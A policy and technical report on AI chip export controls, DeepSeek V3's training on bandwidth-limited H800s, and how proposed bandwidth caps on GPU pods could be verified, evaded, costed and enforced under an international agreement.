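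Zhao and colleagues' performance figures for V3 imply that an H800 can perform about 988 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its computing score is therefore about 15,800, more than three times the threshold, but it needed no license under this test because its bandwidth was low enough. NVIDIA could not have raised the bandwidth much closer to 600 GB/s, because the rule counted all of a chip's connections, including PCIe, which adds about 128 GB/s and brings the total to about 528 GB/s.

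The rule did not slow the network between servers. Each H800 in DeepSeek's cluster had its own 400 Gb/s (50 GB/s) InfiniBand card. H100 clusters typically have the same bandwidth per GPU between servers, although Zhao and colleagues describe the cards as compensation for the H800's slower NVLink connections inside each server.

### Why the bureau dropped the bandwidth test

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the test. The bureau had learned that some chips outside the original rule offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". That description fits the A800 and H800. The bureau announced in a press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, that it was removing "interconnect bandwidth" as a criterion, citing public comments, recent technology and its own analysis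 of how the first rule had affected national security.

Under the new test, any chip with a computing score of at least 4,800 needed a license, whatever its bandwidth. Both of NVIDIA's China models scored above that threshold. A data center chip with a score of at least 1,600 also needed a license if its performance density, the score divided by the chip's area, was high. The bureau added the density rule so that buyers could not combine many smaller chips into an equally powerful cluster.

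In the rule's text, the Bureau of Industry and Security told a public commenter that it was keeping the data-rate criterion. But the thresholds listed elsewhere in the text don't include that criterion, and the press release confirms its removal, so the reply is probably a drafting error.

The bureau's judgment is some evidence that halving NVLink bandwidth did little to hinder training. Outsiders cannot fully check that judgment because the bureau relied on intelligence as well as public comments and news reports.

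Export rules still restrict some chips based on bandwidth. The 2022 rule also created a lower category for chips with a data rate of at least 150 GB/s or modest computing speed. Exporting these chips to countries such as Iran and North Korea requires a license. The 2023 rule changed only a technical note in that category.

Bandwidth became a criterion for exports to China again in April 2025, when the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a license to sell the H20 there. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth, but the government set it in a notice to the company and didn't add a new threshold to the published rule. NVIDIA had designed the H20 to comply with the 2023 test, which measured computing speed but not bandwidth, so the chip had much less computing speed and kept the full 900 GB/s of NVLink. NVIDIA had responded to the earlier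 rule in the same way, by reducing the property that the rule measured and leaving the other unchanged.

### How DeepSeek trained V3

DeepSeek (2024) trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in 256 servers. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days. Later stages brought the total to 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. That total excludes earlier research and test runs. Zhao and colleagues calculate that training took 250 billion operations per token, which implies about 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations for pretraining. This is nearly four times the level at which the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training.

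V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which made communication a serious problem. Each expert layer has 256 experts to choose from, and DeepSeek spread them over eight servers. Every token goes to eight of them, so a large amount of data has to cross the InfiniBand network. Without countermeasures, the chips would have spent about as much time communicating as computing. DeepSeek's main countermeasures were:

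| Choice | What it saved |
|---|---|
| No tensor parallelism | The heaviest traffic over NVLink |
| At most four servers per token | Up to half of the expert traffic over InfiniBand |
| 8-bit values on the way to the experts | A quarter of the expert traffic |
| Communicating while computing | Up to half of the running time |

The limit of four servers works because InfiniBand carries each token only once to each server. The token arrives at one GPU, which forwards it over NVLink to the GPUs that hold the chosen experts. DeepSeek puts usable NVLink bandwidth at 160 GB/s, 3.2 times that of InfiniBand, so a token could use an average of 3.2 experts in each server before NVLink caused any delay. A token whose eight experts are on four servers uses an average of two per server. Even the reduced NVLink therefore had spare capacity for this traffic, and the tighter constraint was InfiniBand, which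 the export rule had not affected.

DeepSeek wrote a pipeline schedule called DualPipe so that its chips could communicate and compute at the same time. It feeds data into the pipeline from both ends and pairs a forward pass on one piece of data with a backward pass on another. The chips compute one while the data for the other is in transit. DualPipe requires the chips to hold two copies of the parameters, but DeepSeek found that this took little extra memory because it had spread the experts across so many chips.

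Communication also used up some of each chip's processing power. The H800 has 132 processing units, according to ICLE, a law and economics research center, and DeepSeek assigned 20 of them (about 15 percent) to moving data.

### What the limit cost

No one has published the same training run on H100s, so the slowdown factor is unknown. In the closest thing to a controlled experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained V3 on all 2,048 GPUs with two different layouts of the InfiniBand network, and processed 272.8 billion tokens a day with one and 272.5 billion with the other. Repeating the experiment with NVLink at 400 and 900 GB/s would measure the slowdown, but it would need H100s.

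The published details give a rough upper bound on one part of the slowdown. If 20 processing units were set aside only because NVLink was slow, faster links would free them and raise computing speed by at most 18 percent. The real gain would probably be smaller, because much of these units' work is sending data over InfiniBand and passing it on within the server, which an H100 cluster would also have to do.

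It is harder to tell how much DeepSeek lost by giving up tensor parallelism. Zhao and colleagues report that DeepSeek avoided it in training because limited NVLink bandwidth made it inefficient. DeepSeek might have used it with full-speed links, but it also describes tensor parallelism as resource-intensive in general, and it saved enough memory in other ways to do without it.

Utilization figures don't resolve this either. V3's training reached 39 to 44 percent of the H800's 16-bit peak, depending on how one counts some operations. But DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in 8 bits, and the chip's 8-bit peak is twice as high. Measured against that peak, utilization was only about 19 to 22 percent, compared with Patel and Nishball's maximum of about 35 percent for H100s. Slower NVLink could explain some of the gap, but so could the heavy expert traffic over InfiniBand or the operations that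 DeepSeek kept at higher precision.

The low number of chip-hours is also weak evidence that bandwidth doesn't matter. V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and by Zhao and colleagues' count, training it takes about a tenth as many operations per token as training Llama 3.1 405B. That saving comes from the model's design and would have been available on any chip.

Chip-hours leave out some of the effort, such as the time engineers spent writing custom communication software. Published results also overrepresent companies that adapted, because a company that failed to adapt would have had less reason to publish.

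Export rules may have hindered DeepSeek more by limiting how many chips it had than by limiting their bandwidth. Its network design could connect up to 16,384 GPUs, but Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over 2,000. At the same efficiency, a full-size cluster could have processed V3's training data in about a week.

### Designing chips around a limit

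Chip designers can also adapt by improving whatever the rules don't limit. In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) searched for the best designs that comply with limits on computing score, bandwidth and performance density. Their optimized designs were 4 percent faster at prefill and 27 percent faster at decode than a restricted chip.

The larger gain in decode makes sense, because decode depends mainly on memory speed and the 2022 rule explicitly excluded memory from the data rate it limited. However, the study covers inference, not training, and considers several limits together, so it doesn't show the effect of a bandwidth limit alone.

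Ning and Wentzlaff also found that computing speed alone poorly predicts how well a chip will run a model. When they combined a limit on speed with limits on architectural features, the range of performance among compliant designs became up to 42 times narrower. A regulator who sets a single threshold can therefore allow chips that perform much better than intended. A cap on pods has the same weakness if the agreement doesn't also limit their memory.

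### How a cap on pods differs

The table compares the limit on the H800 with the caps suggested by Lucid Computing and by Sarbakysh and Moskvin, applied to a 72-GPU rack. All speeds are one-way.

| | Export limit on the H800 | Proposed caps on a pod |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Inside the chip | On the links that leave the pod |
| Links affected | Scale-up | Scale-out |
| Normal speed | 450 GB/s per chip | 3.6 TB/s per rack |
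| Limited speed | 200 GB/s per chip | 125 MB/s or 1 MB/s per rack |
| Reduction | 2.25-fold | 29,000-fold or 3.6 million-fold |

DeepSeek's methods were well suited to bandwidth that had been roughly halved. Sending each token to fewer servers, using 8-bit values and overlapping communication with computation could together cut the bandwidth needed by a factor of about five at most. A severe cap would require savings hundreds or thousands of times larger.

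V3's training would have been very vulnerable to a cap on scale-out links. The model represents each token as about 7,000 values and sends them to as many as four servers and back in almost all of its 61 layers. Each value takes three bytes for the round trip, so the forward and backward passes together move about 10 MB per token. At 273 billion tokens a day, each of the 256 servers would have sent up to about 125 GB/s, roughly a third of what its InfiniBand cards could carry. A cap of 125 MB/s around each server would have slowed the run about a thousandfold.

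Under such a cap, DeepSeek would have had to train V3 differently, with larger pods and probably low-communication training between them. The V3 run offers no evidence about how well that would have worked, because DeepSeek's scale-out links were fast enough to synchronize at every step.

A limit inside the chip also harms inference more than a cap at the pod's boundary does. Zhao and colleagues estimate that a system with 50 GB/s links between its chips could generate at most 67 tokens per second for each user of V3, compared with about 1,200 in a rack where every chip has 900 GB/s. Both figures are theoretical maximums, but the gap between them is a reason to leave the links inside a pod unrestricted. A cap at the boundary could restrict training far more than the export rule did, and it would not slow the exchange of data between experts during inference.

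A government can correct a mistake more easily with an external cap than with a limit built into the chip. The bureau could tighten its rule only for future sales. The H800s already in China kept working, and DeepSeek released V3 more than a year after the revised rule took effect. A verifier who controlled the devices around a pod could lower the cap on chips an operator already had. But the H800's built-in limit needed no inspectors, while an external cap works only as long as the operator cannot route data around it.

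## Rewiring, undeclared links and the cost of retrofitting

A bandwidth cap works only if the inspector knows every link that leaves the pod, the limiting device is the one both sides agreed on, and nobody can change the links or the device without being detected. Published views on whether data centers could meet these conditions rest on expert judgment rather than tests.

Undeclared links can undo most of a cap's effect. Scher and Thiergart warn that a hidden connection of about 500 Mb/s (62.5 MB/s), similar to a 5G phone's, could let a pod take part in a distributed training run. With 4-bit updates every 500 steps, a 1 MB/s cap would slow the training of R1 about 68-fold, but a hidden 500 Mb/s link from every pod would cut the slowdown to about twofold. Ordinary equipment can cause the same problem. A single 1 Gb/s management port on a GB300 rack matches the whole cap Lucid Computing proposes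 for a rack.

O'Gara and colleagues point out that an evader could use a few compromised devices to pass gradients between clusters that are supposed to be separate, which could cost much less than compromising every chip. The risk is greater when pods are large, because a big training run then needs fewer of them.

Most of the designs defer the problem of undeclared links. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* puts the search for secret communication devices out of scope, and Lucid Computing likewise excludes a complete analysis of physical security. Scher and Thiergart think inspections and cameras would be straightforward. They are less sure about proving that a pod has no other way to communicate, although they expect a solution.

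### Safeguards for each kind of failure

| What could go wrong | Main safeguards |
|---|---|
| Someone adds or moves a cable | Declared wiring plan, random inspections, cameras |
| Data leaves through the management or storage network | A cap on every network, physically separate cables |
| A wireless device sends data out of the pod | Inspection inside the servers, shielded enclosures |
| Someone alters or swaps the limiting device | Seals, hardware attestation, a second device from a rival maker |
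| Someone carries data out on a drive | Declared storage, checks on equipment that enters or leaves |

The operator would declare a wiring plan, and inspectors would compare it with the actual cables. Cankaya notes that the position of a wire is more reliable evidence than the address information in the traffic. Physically separate networks are also easier to cover because they leave fewer paths to check, so operators who combine their storage and ordinary networks might have to separate them first.

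Baker and colleagues suggest inspecting new data centers during construction, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear facilities to make sure they have no hidden rooms or pipes. In an existing data center, inspectors would have to trace cables they had not seen installed.

Inspectors would not have to check every pod on each visit, because a large training run needs many pods. Suppose a data center has 200,000 GPUs in about 2,800 racks and the operator secretly alters 90 of the racks, roughly the number of GB300 racks needed to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 100 days. An inspector who checked 100 racks at random would have about a 96 percent chance of picking at least one altered rack. The inspector would still have to recognize the alteration, and cameras would have to cover the time between visits.

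Lucid Computing recommends opening the GPU servers at least once, at the start, to look for undeclared network parts, especially wireless ones. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. The cage would have to let in power, cooling and the permitted cable. O'Gara and colleagues warn that AI chips give off much more heat than ordinary computing hardware, and that an enclosure has to release this heat without creating a weak point.

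Hardware attestation can show what firmware the limiting device is running. A security module in the device measures the firmware and signs the measurement with a private key, and the verifier compares it with the approved version. The verifier can trust the measurement only as far as it can trust the module. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that counts 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's security technologies of this kind.

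Lucid Computing suggests that the prover and the verifier could each make a traffic shaper and install both in series on the same cable. This would reduce the need to trust either device. The stricter limit would apply, so the verifier could rely on its own device to enforce the cap. The prover would still want to examine that device, since it could also slow or cut off legitimate traffic. For a cap of 125 MB/s (1 Gb/s), the parties could use network ports that support only that speed, because new firmware could not make them much faster.

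A shaper has no effect on data that a person carries out of the building. One ordinary drive can hold the roughly 600 GB that a pod capped at 1 MB/s can send in a week. An agreement would therefore need rules for storage media as well as cables. Replacement parts, which arrive steadily, would need the same checks.

Employees could also report tampering. Rewiring many racks requires workers, and Baker and colleagues argue that whistleblower programs and interviews could expose efforts to defeat technical safeguards. These programs need little preparation, but how well they work depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are.

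### Confidence and lead times

Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of bandwidth limits as "high", meaning they know of no major technological hurdle. They estimate that design and implementation would take less than two years in total, assuming political will comparable to the US response to the September 11 attacks. A less determined effort would probably take longer.

| Measure | Estimated lead time |
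|---|---|
| Monitoring software on the operator's machines | A couple of person-weeks of work |
| Bandwidth cap that uses networking equipment | Less than two years |
| Secure processors and enclosures added to existing chips or servers | One to three years |
| New chips with stronger security | Two to five years |

The software estimate comes from Sarbakysh and Moskvin, and the others come from Scher and Thiergart. The last estimate includes the time for new chips to replace most of those already in use.

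Baker and colleagues are more cautious and expect that a determined state could get around technical verification until researchers make substantial progress. The taps, sensors and chip security features they discuss are more complex than a bandwidth cap, but a cap would rely on many of the same seals, cameras and vetted devices. They recommend running pilot programs, then having expert teams attack the equipment, before manufacturing it in quantity.

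The number of devices also affects the schedule. Baker and colleagues estimate that precise monitoring might require a device for every chip, or millions in total. A cap needs far fewer. They cite an estimate that NVIDIA shipped up to 2 million H100s in 2024. With one shaper per pod of 72 chips, these would need about 28,000 shapers, or twice that if each side supplied one.

O'Gara and colleagues favor retrofits partly because companies will keep installing chips without safeguards until redesigned ones are ready. But they warn that most research on tamper protection concerns small, low-power devices such as smart cards, and that adapting it to AI hardware may take substantial work.

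Cankaya's 2026 note on network taps gives some grounds for optimism. Germany's stock exchange already uses dozens of specialized devices to record traffic from traders who have reasons to hide what they are doing, and a German secure network card is approved for information that NATO classifies as secret. Copper cables are harder to tap than optical ones, and Cankaya expects it would take at least a year of preparation before anyone could start manufacturing copper taps. The difficulty with copper should matter less for a cap around a whole rack, because data centers mostly use copper for short connections within racks and optical fiber for longer ones.

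### Starting with software

Monitoring software relies on the operator's honesty, but it could be running within weeks. It would show the parties what normal traffic looks like before they agree on a cap.

Trusted hardware relies much less on honesty than software does, but the parties would have to wait for it. Until then, operators could install bandwidth-limiting software and unplug most of the links between pods, which requires no new technology. Inspectors could check the empty sockets, while whistleblower programs and national intelligence provided some further assurance. Sealed traffic shapers could replace the software once expert teams had tried to defeat them.

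### What operators would pay

Scher and Thiergart expect the limiting devices to cost little to develop, because existing technology would need only minor changes, but they warn that physical security could be expensive. Neither they nor Lucid Computing gives prices, so the closest guide is Cankaya's estimates for network taps.

In Cankaya's example, tapping all the traffic between a data center with 200,000 GPUs and the outside world would take $885,000 of equipment, about 0.01 percent of the $9.3 billion that Epoch AI estimates xAI's Colossus 1 cost to build. Taps inside a data center would cost more. Tapping the optical parts of the compute network would cost 0.2 to 1.5 percent of the total, and tapping the storage network would cost 0.3 to 0.5 percent.

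The cost of capping every pod probably falls between these figures. Cankaya puts suitable tap hardware at less than $10,000 per unit. Two such devices for each of 2,800 racks would cost up to $56 million, or 0.6 percent of the cost of Colossus 1. A shaper does less than a tap and might be cheaper, but this total leaves out installation, enclosures, cameras and inspectors. Replacing the chips would cost far more. Baker and colleagues calculate a cost of $120 billion for 4 million H100s at $30,000 each.

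If a shaper failed and cut off a rack for a day, the lost income would exceed the price of both the rack's shapers. Cankaya estimates that 256 GPUs could earn $100,000 a day from inference, which comes to about $28,000 for a rack of 72. With two shapers in series, a fault in either one stops the traffic.

Some enclosures that react to tampering would delete the keys that the hardware needs to start, so a false alarm could shut down a working pod. O'Gara and colleagues also raise this risk. If each of 2,800 racks had one false alarm every ten years, the data center would have more than five a week. If each alarm cost a day of income, the losses would total about $8 million a year. A seal that only shows inspectors that someone has opened the enclosure would avoid these shutdowns. It may be enough to deter an operator who wants to avoid being caught, but it would not stop one who no longer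 cares about being caught.

The fast network between pods would also sit mostly idle. If each of 200,000 GPUs has 400 Gb/s (50 GB/s) of capacity between pods, the optical transceivers at both ends of those links would cost about $180 million at Cankaya's price of $450 each. With a seventh of that capacity, as in the Meta design that Patel and Nishball describe, they would cost about $26 million. Switches and cables would add to both figures. In an existing data center, this money has already been spent. The operator of a new data center could leave out most of that network, and the savings might pay for the shapers.

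The loss of flexibility is harder to estimate. Lucid Computing calls its inference-only rule, which also moves agents' tools outside the pod, the most burdensome part of its design for developers, but it doesn't estimate the cost. A bandwidth cap alone would still let developers fine-tune a model inside one pod, but the inference-only rule would move fine-tuning to other machines, which would need their own form of monitoring. Researchers could also no longer install software in a pod as they needed it.

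### If an operator leaves the agreement

Scher and Thiergart cite the US withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal as an example of how a change in a country's priorities can end an agreement. They do not estimate how long an operator would need to restore full network speed. An administrator could remove a software limit in seconds, and staff could flip physical switches about as fast as they could walk between the racks.

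Reconnecting cables would take longer. If each GPU has one cable and a technician needs five minutes per cable, 20 technicians working eight-hour shifts would reconnect 6,600 GB300 GPUs in less than four days. That many GPUs could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 100 days, so the other parties would have more than three months to respond during the training run.

A larger operator would give much less warning. At the same efficiency, 200,000 of these GPUs could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in just over three days. Reconnecting them all would take 200 technicians about ten days, so most of the warning would come from the rewiring. The parties could lengthen the rewiring by storing the removed switches and transceivers elsewhere under joint seal, or by building new data centers without fast links between pods. Either measure would also delay training if the parties later agreed it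 was safe to resume.

The warning period starts only when someone notices the rewiring. Baker and colleagues suggest cameras that inspectors check on site, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does. If nobody sees the footage until the next visit, an operator could finish a short training run first. A signal sent as soon as someone flips a switch or opens an enclosure would give earlier notice, though the operator would want assurance that it could not carry other information out of the building. Expelling the inspectors would also alert everyone, but the rewiring might be complete by then.

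### Chips that nobody declared

A cap on declared pods does not affect chips elsewhere. An undeclared data center can have full-speed links throughout, so its operator would not need methods for training over slow connections. Scher and Thiergart think a state that already had the chips could probably hide a site with 5,000 of them. With H100s, the site would need about 6 megawatts, roughly what 5,500 US homes use. About 500 data centers worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, and most data center power goes to work other than AI.

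A site of that size could reach the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement in less than three days, at the training speed they assume for H100s. Hidden sites will also become harder to detect by their power use, because chips' computation per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year.

Undeclared chips could also work with capped ones. Clymer's *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes a developer with 95 percent of its computing power in declared data centers, which generate attempts for reinforcement learning, and 5 percent in covert ones, which update the model. Sending each new version of the model to the declared pods would be one of the main obstacles, so a low bandwidth cap would hinder this arrangement even though it would not limit the hidden chips.

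Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of relying on finding secret data centers. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so governments could count new ones there. Baker and colleagues propose checking the location and owner of random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction. Inspectors checking a pod's cables could also count its chips, which would reveal whether the operator had moved any. Chips already in use would be the hardest to account for, because the verifier would have to find out where they went after they were sold.
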